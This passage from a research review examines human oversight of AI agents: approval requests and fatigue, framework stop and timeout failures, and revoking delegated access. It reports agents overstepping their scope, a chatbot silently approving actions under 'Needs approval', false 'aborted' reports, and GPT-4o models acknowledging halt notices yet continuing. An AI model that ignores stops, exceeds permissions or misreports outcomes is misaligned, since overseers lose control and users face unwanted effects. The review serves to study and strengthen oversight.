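People who wrote rules had the least protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with a model reviewer, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

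The rules themselves automatically allowed few extra actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The tasks never required reading private information, so a "never" rule for it would not have hindered them, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known in advance that it was unnecessary, and keeping the decision open may have seemed prudent.

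It isn't clear why this group approved so much. People who had written "never" for a category got no requests in it, so those who were asked may already have been more willing. But this can't explain the whole difference, because 60% of the extra actions went ahead even when the total includes those that a "never" rule blocked.

Approving an extra action isn't always a mistake. At least 84% of each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have welcomed the idea. Someone who hears about the $12 insurance and says yes has consented to it, even though they never asked for it.

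It is more worrying that participants sometimes approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, they said how an assistant should treat some example actions. In the group with rules, 56 requests concerned extra actions that the same person had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. People may change their minds, but the whole study took about 11 minutes on average, so at least some of these approvals were probably careless.

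The experiment involved no real money or messages, and real users might take more care. Yan also added people to the group with rules after the initial random assignment, though the result was similar without them. The experiment shows that an "ask" rule offers little protection if people then say yes, but not that writing rules makes people careless, since the three designs differed in several ways. Yan suggests that before a user picks "ask", the software should show examples of the requests they'll get.

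### Undoability, scope and fatigue

Professional users describe their decisions in more detail. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Nearly all participants (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 81% were more willing when the access had clear limits. Two-thirds were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. An agent can still go beyond its task while staying within its permissions. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too.

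The evidence on whether actions can be undone comes mainly from the interviews. One practitioner, whose agent had asked to delete the entire C drive, relies on backups and version control to recover from mistakes. In the survey, 69% were less likely to approve deleting files than other requests, but only 23% would never approve it. Salerno and colleagues infer that people consider both the type of action and what they could recover, and recommend that requests show whether and how an action can be undone.

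Fatigue weakens this judgment. Just under half of respondents said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

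For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. If software infers from an exhausted user's clicks that the user always allows deletions, it will stop asking about the actions the user most needs a chance to refuse.

### What people do with deployed agents

Self-reports have limits, since few people like to admit that they don't read what they approve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead uses records of millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026.

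In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions among experienced users as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came from people who already had enough help. Experienced users may also give agents harder tasks,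 which need more correction. The rise in interruptions doesn't show that users catch harmful actions in time.

Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls made through its API, which other companies use to build agents. About 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. This is an upper estimate, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, looked irreversible.

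That is far below the share in Waghmare and Sufi's catalog, where more than a fifth of the tools were irreversible. Both figures can be right if agents use harmless tools much more often, as coding agents do when they read files. At a rate of 0.8%, a task with 250 tool calls would contain two irreversible actions on average. An agent that mainly sends email or buys things would presumably take many more.

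Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would also accept 93% of requests if 93% were for things the user wanted.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked how 400 people's behavior changed over 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. The reviews covered finished code rather than requests to act. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The number of comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. The study didn't measure code quality directly, so it can't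 separate earned trust from habit.

The most recent figures come from *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. It found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, only slightly less than the overall figure.

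Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Most of this difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Wu and colleagues suggest that some developers rely on watching the agent instead, but a survey can't establish this. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can also be reasonable.

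### Fewer requests or more chances to refuse

Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making anyone safer. Yan's experiment gives this some support. The group with a model reviewer got 10 approval requests instead of 18, and only slightly more of the extra actions went ahead. Most of the requests they didn't get were about things they had already asked for.

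But that reviewer happened to forward every action that mattered. Whoever decides which requests to leave out will sometimes leave out one that matters, and the user then loses their only chance to refuse. Anthropic tested Claude Code's classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff and found that it blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted.

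In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had specifically consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier is an improvement for people who would otherwise approve everything automatically, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step back for someone who reads each request carefully.

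It also matters whether users know when the software skips approval requests. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, they chose "Needs approval", but it sometimes approved actions itself without telling them, including creating an email draft. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so they could stop this only by blocking the tool. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode had the opposite problem. It asked about every action covered by a permission, and users couldn't approve any in advance.

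A draft is harmless, but the setting was misleading. Someone who picks "Needs approval" has agreed to let the agent use a tool only if it asks first. Users can waive that condition by writing a rule that makes a request unnecessary, but software that skips the request without telling them takes that choice away.

Watching an agent and interrupting it can't fully replace approval. It works well when an agent spends twenty minutes editing files that the user can restore, but it would not have helped PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

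The earlier conclusion still looks right: an agent should ask first only when a step is hard or costly to reverse, and it can skip the request if the user has already given specific consent. On Anthropic's figures, asking only about irreversible steps would mean fewer than one request per hundred actions. But those steps are hard to identify, as the disagreement over Waghmare and Sufi's labels showed. Software should therefore also ask when it can't tell whether an action is reversible, even though this brings back some interruptions.

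### What a request must show

A user can't give informed consent to a command whose effects they don't understand. A request about an irreversible step should tell them:

- what will change, in plain words, including any amount of money and who will receive a message or file
- whether anyone can undo it, who that is, how long they have and what it would cost
- whether the user asked for this step or the agent chose it
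- what will happen if they refuse
- whether the answer covers only this action or later ones too

For the old ticket, the request might read: "Cancel your original flight? You'll lose the $600 fare, and the airline doesn't have to reinstate the booking. You've already paid for the new flight. If you say no, you'll keep both tickets. Your answer applies only to this booking."

There is some evidence that concrete information helps. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review. These developers may just be more careful, and Wu and colleagues present the idea that previews improve decisions as a hypothesis for others to test.

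However, clear wording isn't enough. In Yan's experiment, every group saw plain descriptions of each action, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and still approved between 40% and 67% of the extra actions they were asked about. Marking unrequested steps as such might help, but the experiment didn't test that.

People sometimes agree to things without reading them, and we often still hold them to the agreement if they had a fair chance to read it. A single clear request before the cancellation gives the traveler that chance. If the same request is the hundredth in an hour and looks like the other ninety-nine, the provider has a much weaker claim that the traveler agreed to lose the fare.

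## Stopping an agent mid-task

A user who approved a step carelessly, or was never asked to approve it, can still try to stop the task. Most agent software offers a way to do this, but actions the agent has already started may continue elsewhere after its work on the screen stops.

### What a stop should guarantee

Khan sets out four conditions that people reasonably expect a stop to meet. They concern "gated" effects, meaning those that the user's controls are supposed to govern:

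- While a task is paused for approval, no gated effect occurs.
- An action that the user refuses never takes effect.
- When a paused task resumes, it doesn't repeat anything it has already done.
- Once the user sees that a task has ended through cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from it takes effect.

No vendor explicitly promises all these conditions. Khan infers them from the names of the controls and from documentation, such as a statement that developers can "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". Someone who reads that would expect the whole task to wait.

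A stop also has to reach more than the running tool. Joshi adds open approval requests, sub-agents and what the model is told afterwards. If "Cancel your ticket?" stays on the screen after the traveler presses Stop, a late click on "Allow" may still cancel the ticket. It is also a mistake to tell the model that the user refused an action when the stop only closed the request. The model may then avoid that action after the task resumes, although the user never objected to it.

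Typing a message is different from using a stop control. In the research agent described in *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), a stop immediately cuts off the model's reply, flags every running sub-agent and interrupts blocked tools. Any other message waits until the current turn ends. This is sensible if users know which they are sending. Summer Yue meant her messages to OpenClaw as stops, but the software apparently treated them as ordinary messages.

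### Six frameworks

Many developers build agents with a framework, a toolkit that supplies the basic loop and functions for pausing and cancelling. Khan tested six frameworks by running small fixed programs and logging when each effect occurred. The programs contained no AI model, so the results don't depend on how any model behaves.

| Framework | Parallel action runs while approval is pending | Action runs twice on resuming | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
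|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Only from a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Only from a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Only from a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes, from a worker thread | After the deadline, but before CrewAI reports it |

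None of the six behaved correctly throughout. But three never repeated an action when resuming, and two handled timeouts properly, so these failures are avoidable.

### While the user is deciding

Suppose that in one step of the trip, an agent plans to cancel the old ticket, which needs approval, and to email the host about the new dates.

1. The framework starts both actions in parallel.
2. The cancellation reaches its approval request and pauses.
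3. The email goes out.
4. The framework hands back control, and the traveler sees the request.
5. The traveler says no, but the host has already heard that the trip has moved.

This failure occurred in all five frameworks that offer approval before an action. A faster reaction wouldn't help, because the parallel action finishes before anyone can answer. In one demonstration, a real web request arrived 512 milliseconds before a scripted refusal.

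Khan then generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval request and one to three effects. All 577 effects parallel to the request in the same step occurred during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that followed the request on the same branch. The pause therefore holds back later steps but not parallel effects in the same step as the request.

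It is less clear that every parallel action should wait. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent continue other tasks while a request is pending, so that one unanswered question doesn't block everything. This is harmless if the agent is looking up train times, but a problem if it is sending the email, which is true only if the traveler agrees to move the trip. An action should be free to continue only if the user has already allowed it regardless of the answer to the pending question.

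If developers can't tell which actions depend on the answer, they can pause all of them. The Strands Agents toolkit lets them pause a single tool call or a whole batch before any of it runs.

### When the task resumes

A LangGraph workflow consists of units called nodes. When a person answers an approval request, the node that sent it restarts from the beginning. Suppose a node pays for a traveler's new ticket and then requests approval to cancel the old one. When the traveler approves, the node restarts and the agent pays for the new ticket again.

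LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, documents this behavior, so developers who read the manual can plan for it. The usual remedy is to put the payment in one node and the question in the next. In Khan's random workflows, the node with the question ran again every time, but effects in other completed nodes were never repeated. One developer complains in the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* that splitting nodes like this "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime". It is also easy to forget, and the user then pays twice.

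LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK avoid the problem by keeping a record of completed work and checking it when the task resumes. The record should also preserve exactly what the user approved. The system in *Agent-First Tool API* saves the full tool call, including its inputs, before asking for approval and then runs that saved call, so the agent can't ask about one fare and pay another.

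### After a cancellation or a timeout

Whether a cancellation works can depend on how the tool is written. An asynchronous tool hands back control at intervals, which gives the framework a chance to stop it. An ordinary Python tool often runs on a worker thread, a separate line of execution that the framework can't interrupt. In LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK, the same action stopped cleanly when it was asynchronous but took effect after the cancellation when it ran on a worker thread, a difference the user would not see on screen. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous actions took effect after the cancellation.

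Joshi found the same fault in Joshi's own harness. In all three trials, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced the result "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished. The false report may be worse than the delay, because a user who believes it might repeat the command by hand, and the model might repeat it too. When software can't determine whether an action finished, Joshi recommends that it report the outcome as unknown and instruct the model to check before trying again.

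According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of interrupting AI agents, stopping an agent is hardest when a human oversees it only occasionally or not at all. Timeouts matter most when nobody is watching, because they are among the few stops that work without anyone present.

LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no time limit for a whole run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program. Both reported that time was up, but the action still took effect afterwards. LangGraph.js failed in the same way. In LlamaIndex Workflows, no action took effect after the time limit. The OpenAI Agents SDK stopped asynchronous tools correctly and refused to accept a time limit on a tool that it couldn't interrupt. Refusing is better than offering a limit that doesn't work, though it may annoy developers.

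A stop needs to be prompt as well as truthful, but the four conditions don't require promptness. CrewAI kept its caller waiting past the deadline, let the action finish, and only then reported a timeout. Nothing took effect after the report, so CrewAI technically met the condition, even though the time limit hadn't stopped the action.

To be accurate, the screen should show "stopping" and "stopped" as separate states. If a payment has already been sent when the traveler presses the stop button, the software can block all other actions, show that one payment is still in progress, and report the task as stopped once it has confirmed whether the payment went through.

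### How often would an action escape?

The tests above show what the frameworks allow. To see whether real models would trigger the parallel failure, Khan gave four models three tasks that seemed likely to produce it and ran their plans through LangGraph. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

| Model | Runs in which an action escaped, of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
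| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 |

Whenever a model requested the important action in the same turn as another tool call, the action was not stopped. GPT-4o gave similar results on LlamaIndex Workflows and LangGraph.js.

The setup was somewhat artificial, however. The models' plans combined one important action with harmless lookups, and Khan's test workflow then placed that action beside the approval request rather than after it, so the pause couldn't hold it. The 215 runs show that real models produce plans with this risky structure and that the framework doesn't contain them, but not how often an action runs despite the pause in ordinary use.

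On more natural tasks, the fault mostly did not appear. Khan recorded GPT-4o and Claude working through customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, from a benchmark that other researchers had written. The models often looked things up in parallel but generally made changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches of tool calls that included a change also included a lookup. GPT-4o put two or more changes in 9 of its 52 batches, while Claude never did.

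This caution is a tendency of the models and may not last. Khan also wrote five tasks that each called for two separate changes, such as releasing a piece of software and telling the team. GPT-4o requested both changes at once in all 500 runs. Such tasks aren't unusual. In the customer-service benchmark, 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks need at least two changes. A developer who relies on the model to act one step at a time could lose that protection by switching to a faster model.

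Public reports offer only partial support. Khan found 13 reports of users or developers running into one of these faults. Five involved parallel approvals, but none of those five describes an action that took effect while somebody was still deciding. Khan suggests that people may not notice when this happens, or may blame the tool, which is possible but hard to check.

### A gate outside the framework

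Khan argues that a framework that runs actions in parallel and pauses only one of them has three options: run the actions one at a time, let some take effect despite the pause, or check each action at the point where it would take effect. Khan's program SoundGate does the last of these from outside the framework.

Before a tool acts, it sends the gate the name of the task and a label for the action, such as "refund order 1187". The gate then goes through these checks in order:

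1. If the user has cancelled the task, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action once, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If the user has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until the user decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

The tool acts only if the gate releases it. A worker thread that survives a cancellation can keep computing, but its payment fails the first check. An action's label has to stay the same when a framework repeats the action, or the gate won't detect the duplicate. If two different actions share a label by mistake, the gate blocks the second, which is inconvenient but doesn't cause an unwanted effect.

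With the gate in place, no action escaped in the same 1,200 runs, and the gate blocked every failure that Khan had found in the six frameworks. To see whether the gate also interfered with legitimate work, Khan ran 20 of the shop tasks through it. It released all 20 changes the agent requested, adding about a millisecond to each. But the test approved every change automatically, so it measured only the delay added by the software, not the time a person would take to answer.

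The gate works only if every effect passes through it. A tool that a developer forgets to connect can still act freely, and finding all such tools in a large program may be most of the work. Developers can reduce the risk by having the operating system block the agent's tools from reaching any network address except the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed. Changes to local files need separate restrictions. If the gate fails, the tools must not act, so an outage also stops useful work.

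Switching to a different engine wouldn't remove the need for such a check. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system designed to resume long processes after crashes. Temporal didn't repeat a completed action when it resumed, but a parallel action still ran during an approval pause. A tool that regularly checked for cancellation stopped in time, but one that never checked did not.

Some actions have more than one commit point. A hotel, for example, may reserve money by authorizing a payment and collect it later by capturing the payment. The gate treats these as two actions. If the user approves the authorization but refuses the capture, the money stays reserved until somebody cancels the authorization. The gate also can't recall an action it released just before the user pressed Stop.

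Finally, somebody has to decide what happens if the user never answers. Khan's gate can use a timer that rejects the held action when time runs out. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a pause can have a time limit, after which the agent resumes even if the condition it was waiting for hasn't been met. That may suit a pause for an automatic check, but not one for a person's consent.

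### Where it is safe to stop

A stop that works perfectly can still do harm if, for example, the agent has cancelled a user's old ticket but not yet paid for the new one. Killing a tool while it is moving a folder may also leave some of the files in the old location and the rest in the new one.

A safe stopping point is a moment when no action is half finished and the user could live with the result if nothing more happened. For the trip, in the order the agent first planned it, the right response to a stop depends on when it arrives:

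| When the traveler presses Stop | What the traveler has | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| During the search | The old ticket | Stop immediately |
| After holding the new seat | The old ticket and a temporary hold | Stop, and report when the hold ends |
| While the airline is processing the cancellation | Possibly no ticket | Start nothing new, find out whether the cancellation went through, and report it |
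| After the cancellation, before payment | No ticket and a hold that is running out | Stop, explain this at once, and offer to buy the seat |
| After payment, before the email | The new ticket, and a host who expects the old dates | Stop, and offer to send the email |

Some frameworks let developers choose when a stop takes effect. CloudWeGo's *Chapter 11*, a guide to an open-source agent framework, describes three options: stopping immediately, at the end of the current turn, or at the next safe point, such as between two tool calls. According to CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*, software that interrupts an agent with an urgent message can wait for a safe point and, if none comes within a time limit such as five seconds, immediately cancel the agent and any sub-agents. The time limit prevents a tool that never finishes from delaying the stop forever.

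A safe point for the software to stop may be a bad one for the user. For example, an agent stopped between two tool calls could have cancelled the user's old ticket but not yet paid for the new one. The framework can't detect this danger unless a developer has marked the two actions as belonging together.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a standard "halt" notice that a server can send to a running agent. On receiving it, the agent must issue no more commands, even if its task is unfinished. It should complete "only the minimal step needed to leave a safe state" and then report what it did.

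This rule works well for a half-copied folder but is risky for the ticket. Buying the new seat is arguably the minimal step that would make the traveler safe, but it is also a large purchase by an agent the traveler has just told to stop, perhaps because the trip has been cancelled. A narrower rule would let an agent finish or reverse an action it has already begun, if that commits the user to nothing new, but require the user's approval before it makes another payment or sends another message.

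After the agent cancels the old ticket and before it pays for the new one, the interface could offer two buttons, "Finish the change, then stop" and "Stop now". It should explain that the second leaves the traveler without a ticket. If the agent buys the new ticket before canceling the old one, the traveler doesn't face this choice.

### Stop controls in deployed agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic survey of these controls, covering 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. The researchers found no documented way to stop four others, even though these run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n.

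On some business platforms, a customer can stop an agent only by stopping all agents at once or withdrawing the whole deployment. A company with one misbehaving agent would have to interrupt the work of all the others, which gives it a reason to hesitate before using the stop.

Browser agents left the least room to intervene. Once a user had instructed Browser Use's agent or Perplexity's Comet, they could not easily steer it until it finished. The same was true of five of the 30 agents overall. By contrast, five agents had a mode that let the user watch important actions live.

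These counts are based on public documents. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the stop controls, so some of the 20 documented stops may have the faults that Khan found, and some of the four agents with no documented stop may have one. Products have also changed since the end of 2025. There is little other evidence. According to the AI Agent Index website, only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy disclose any safety evaluation of how they behave as agents.

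Developer documentation often states more plainly what a stop does. The release notes for Strands Agents *v1.0.0-rc.3* (2026) explain that the toolkit checks for cancellation while the model is replying and before each tool starts, but never forcibly interrupts a running tool. A payment that has begun will therefore finish unless the payment tool itself checks for cancellation.

When an agent is stopped, Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) cancels open requests to the model, keeps completed events in the session's history and discards partial ones. Discarding a partial event doesn't recall a message that a tool has already sent, so a developer may need a separate record to tell the user what happened.

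OpenAI's interface for building agents lets an application send an event that cancels the current turn. The application's developer decides whether users see a stop button.

### How models respond to an interruption

Users often want to change a task rather than end it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026) tested six models on 165 web tasks, such as managing an online shop or finding places on a map. About 60% of the way through each task, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or dropped a detail.

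When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 44%, Claude Haiku 4.5 about 38%, and three models from other developers between 23% and 30%. Most of the successes came within the first ten actions. The models did take in what the user said, since after a correction, those that received the message did far better than those that didn't, which almost always failed.

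The scores don't isolate the effect of interruption, because the comparison runs never received the new information. Some failures probably occurred because the tasks were hard. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

Voice agents have a similar problem. *IHBench* (2026) gives the example of a caller who interrupts an agent's explanation of an insurance claim to say that the address was their work address, not their home address. The agent should stop talking, record the correction, avoid repeating what the caller has already heard, and continue from the right step.

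Stopping requires less of an agent than this, but some models handle it worse. Munirathinam had agents carry out a harmless check of a server's disk space, memory and workload. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice that the operation had been halted and that it should issue no further commands. The notice appeared either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation.

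GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini didn't stop in any of 40 trials, and ran about two and a half more commands on average. They never mentioned the notice when it was in the command's output, and when it was in the conversation they acknowledged it every time but still finished the job. On the same server, with the notice in the output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials.

An agent has some reason to ignore an order in a command's output, since whoever controls the server could have put it there. That doesn't excuse ignoring the same order in the conversation. However, carrying on did no damage here, and these models are old. Munirathinam's final experiment included some newer ones, such as Claude Sonnet 5, on a simulated task. When the notice only asked them to stop, six models stopped in 28 of 120 trials, and 20 of those 28 were Gemini's.

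In the same experiment, Munirathinam tried a small program that watched the tools' output and ended the agent's loop as soon as the notice appeared. It stopped the agent in all 120 trials with a notice and in none of the 60 without one. Munirathinam acknowledges that this result follows almost automatically from the design, because the model never gets another turn. The reason to build stops this way is that they work whether or not the agent has an incentive to accept them. The program cannot stop an agent that runs outside its loop, so Munirathinam falls back on killing the process, cutting its network connection or revoking its credentials in those cases.

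## Withdrawing authority from agents and sub-agents

If an agent ignores an instruction to stop, the user can still withdraw its authority so that the services it uses block it. For example, a mail server that no longer accepts the agent's login won't send its messages, whatever the model does. But the withdrawal has to reach every service and sub-agent involved, and some services may already have accepted work that can continue without the login.

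### How an agent holds authority

An agent that uses its user's own login can do everything the user can, as Kiro could with its engineer's access. Many services offer narrower access through OAuth, a standard for letting software use an account without sharing the password. As *Overlaying Governance* describes it, the user approves a request, and an authorization server issues an access token. This digital pass records what the user agreed to, its scope and how long it lasts. The agent presents the token to the service that holds the data, and the service decides whether to carry out the agent's request.

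A token's contents stay fixed once the server has issued it. If a user lets an agent read their calendar for an hour and changes their mind after ten minutes, the token still appears valid for another fifty minutes, so someone has to tell the calendar service to refuse it.

If the main agent gives its sub-agents authority by sharing its own token, services can't tell the agents apart, so the user can't withdraw access from only one of them. Each sub-agent can instead get a new, narrower token. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), such a token identifies the agent that passes on the authority and the agent that receives it, lists the permitted actions, and includes an expiry time and a signature. It also contains a digital fingerprint of the previous token, so a service can trace the chain back to the person who started it.

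*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for proving identity, in a similar way. An airline could then check whether a request comes from an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and whether that person permitted the action. This would make it easier to withdraw the agent's authority, because an airline that sees only the traveler's own login can't refuse the agent without also refusing the traveler.

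South and colleagues also want software to turn plain-language permissions into access rules, but restrictions can get lost in that step. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. If the system turns this into a general permission to send mail, the mail service can check the credential correctly and still let the agent write to Bob.

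Consent also becomes less reliable as agents pass it on. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* would forbid onward delegation unless the person has explicitly allowed it. It also scores each proposed action, with every factor between 0 and 1:

risk = 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × age of the consent + 0.2 × number of handovers + 0.2 × vagueness

In its example, a patient agreed to "daily care" three hours ago, and the third robot in the chain is about to give them medication. Irreversibility is rated 0.6, the age of the consent 0.375 (three hours out of a maximum of eight), the handovers 0.6 and vagueness 0.3, which gives a weighted score of 0.495. This is above the threshold of 0.45, so the robot must ask again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so it can go ahead. The weights are illustrative. The score estimates how unreliable old consent has become, but it can't detect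 that the patient has withdrawn consent, so the withdrawal still has to be communicated down the chain.

### What happens when a user revokes access

Suppose the traveler clicks "Disconnect" in their account settings while two sub-agents are working.

1. The authorization server marks the main agent's token as revoked and stops renewing it.
2. Services that check every token with the server refuse the main agent's next request. Services that check only the signature and expiry time keep accepting the token until it expires.
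3. The sub-agents' tokens may still work. OAuth's token exchange standard, RFC 8693, doesn't require a lasting link between an old token and a new one made from it, so whether revocation spreads depends on how somebody set the system up.
4. A job that is already in a queue may run without checking any token again.

The traveler may see several reassuring signs in the meantime. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why none of them settles the matter:

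| Sign | What it establishes | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The service acknowledges the cancellation | It accepted or attempted the request to cancel | Work already under way, sub-agents and messages in transit |
| The agent's program has exited | One program has ended | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs and credentials held elsewhere |
| The server has revoked the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Tokens derived from it, cached permissions and jobs already accepted |

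One remedy is to revoke everything below the agent as well. *xChk* (2026) describes a production system in which deleting a parent agent also revokes its descendants and their access keys. This is simple, but if the traveler's partner uses the same booking sub-agent under a separate permission, the partner's work stops too. Zhou and Zhang describe a more selective method, VERA, which keeps a shared agent's access as long as at least one independent permission still supports it.

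### What revocation can still prevent

Zhou and Zhang argue that the meaning of revocation should depend on how far an operation has gone. For the trip, the stages look like this:

| Stage | Example | What revocation can do | What else the traveler needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not started | A sub-agent is comparing fares | Prevent the purchase | Nothing |
| Reserved | The airline is holding a seat | Prevent the payment | Someone to release the hold, or time for it to lapse |
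| Submitted | The payment request has gone out, with no reply | Prevent a second attempt | The airline's answer, and its cooperation if it can still cancel |
| Committed | The airline has issued the ticket | Prevent further purchases | A refund |
| Disclosed | A hotel has the traveler's passport number | Prevent further disclosures | The hotel's agreement to delete it |

A failed operation can still reach the last stage. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes an agent that gives a user's address to a restaurant, fails to get a table and tries another restaurant. The first restaurant keeps the address.

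Revocation is least informative when a payment request is at the "submitted" stage. The agent can no longer repeat the payment, but nobody yet knows whether the first attempt succeeded.

### When a whole task has come to rest

Zhu and Wang offer a precise definition of when withdrawn permission can do no more. They call this state "root-scoped authorization quiescence", where the root is the original grant of authority. A task has come to rest, in this sense, when four conditions hold:

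- Every service where the agent could cause a covered effect has put up a barrier against requests that rely on the old permission.
- Every remaining job or credential is finished, blocked, or running under a separate permission that is sufficient by itself.
- A record exists of every relevant effect that a service accepted before its barrier went up.
- Every message between services is accounted for.

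Some programs may still be running for other people, and the trip may be half finished. The definition doesn't require anyone to undo past effects.

To withdraw a permission, the system first retires it in a central ledger in one step, so that nobody can create new authority from it. The system then finds all the work that relies on the permission, and each service puts up its own barrier. These barriers can't all go up at once, so an action that already had permission may get through after the ledger has changed. Each service therefore records what it accepted before its barrier went up.

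Next, the system matches every message a service sent with an outcome at the receiving end. Without this step, two services could both correctly report that they had no pending work while a booking request was still traveling between them. Finally, each service signs a report, and a checker combines the reports into one of three verdicts: at rest, not at rest, or indeterminate.

An indeterminate verdict never becomes "at rest" just because a timeout has expired. If an airline offers no way to block or look up pending requests, the software has to tell the traveler it can't confirm that everything has stopped. This is less reassuring than a confirmation but more useful, because the traveler then knows to call the airline.

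Zhu and Wang tested the method in 17 scenarios. In the main comparison, a worker program had already scheduled an action when the cancellation arrived:

| What the system did | Late action |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | Went through in both runs, although the worker had acknowledged the cancellation |
| Cancelled it and retired the permission | Went through in the one run |
| Cancelled it, retired the permission and put up a barrier | Refused in both runs |

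The barrier also held after a restart and against a program that had started with outdated records. All 17 scenarios ended as expected, and a separate checker rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified.

However, the actions were only entries in a local file, and no real airline, bank or other service took part. The tests show that the program follows its own rules, but not whether companies would supply the reports it needs. The guarantee also requires a complete list of the services involved, which may be hard to keep when an agent finds new ones as it works.

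### Authority that outlasts its purpose

People often don't revoke an agent's access because the task seems to be over. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tests a way to withdraw temporary access automatically. The program, PORTICO, sits between a coding agent and its tools. A written contract lists the files the agent may use from the start, those it may request later, and the events that end each temporary permission.

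In one task, the agent adds an optional time limit to one file and finds it must also edit another. It requests access, receives a temporary handle for the second file and makes the change. Once the tests pass, the handle stops working. The agent can't prolong or reopen access by writing that it still needs the file, because PORTICO accepts only events from trusted sources, such as a test PORTICO ran itself.

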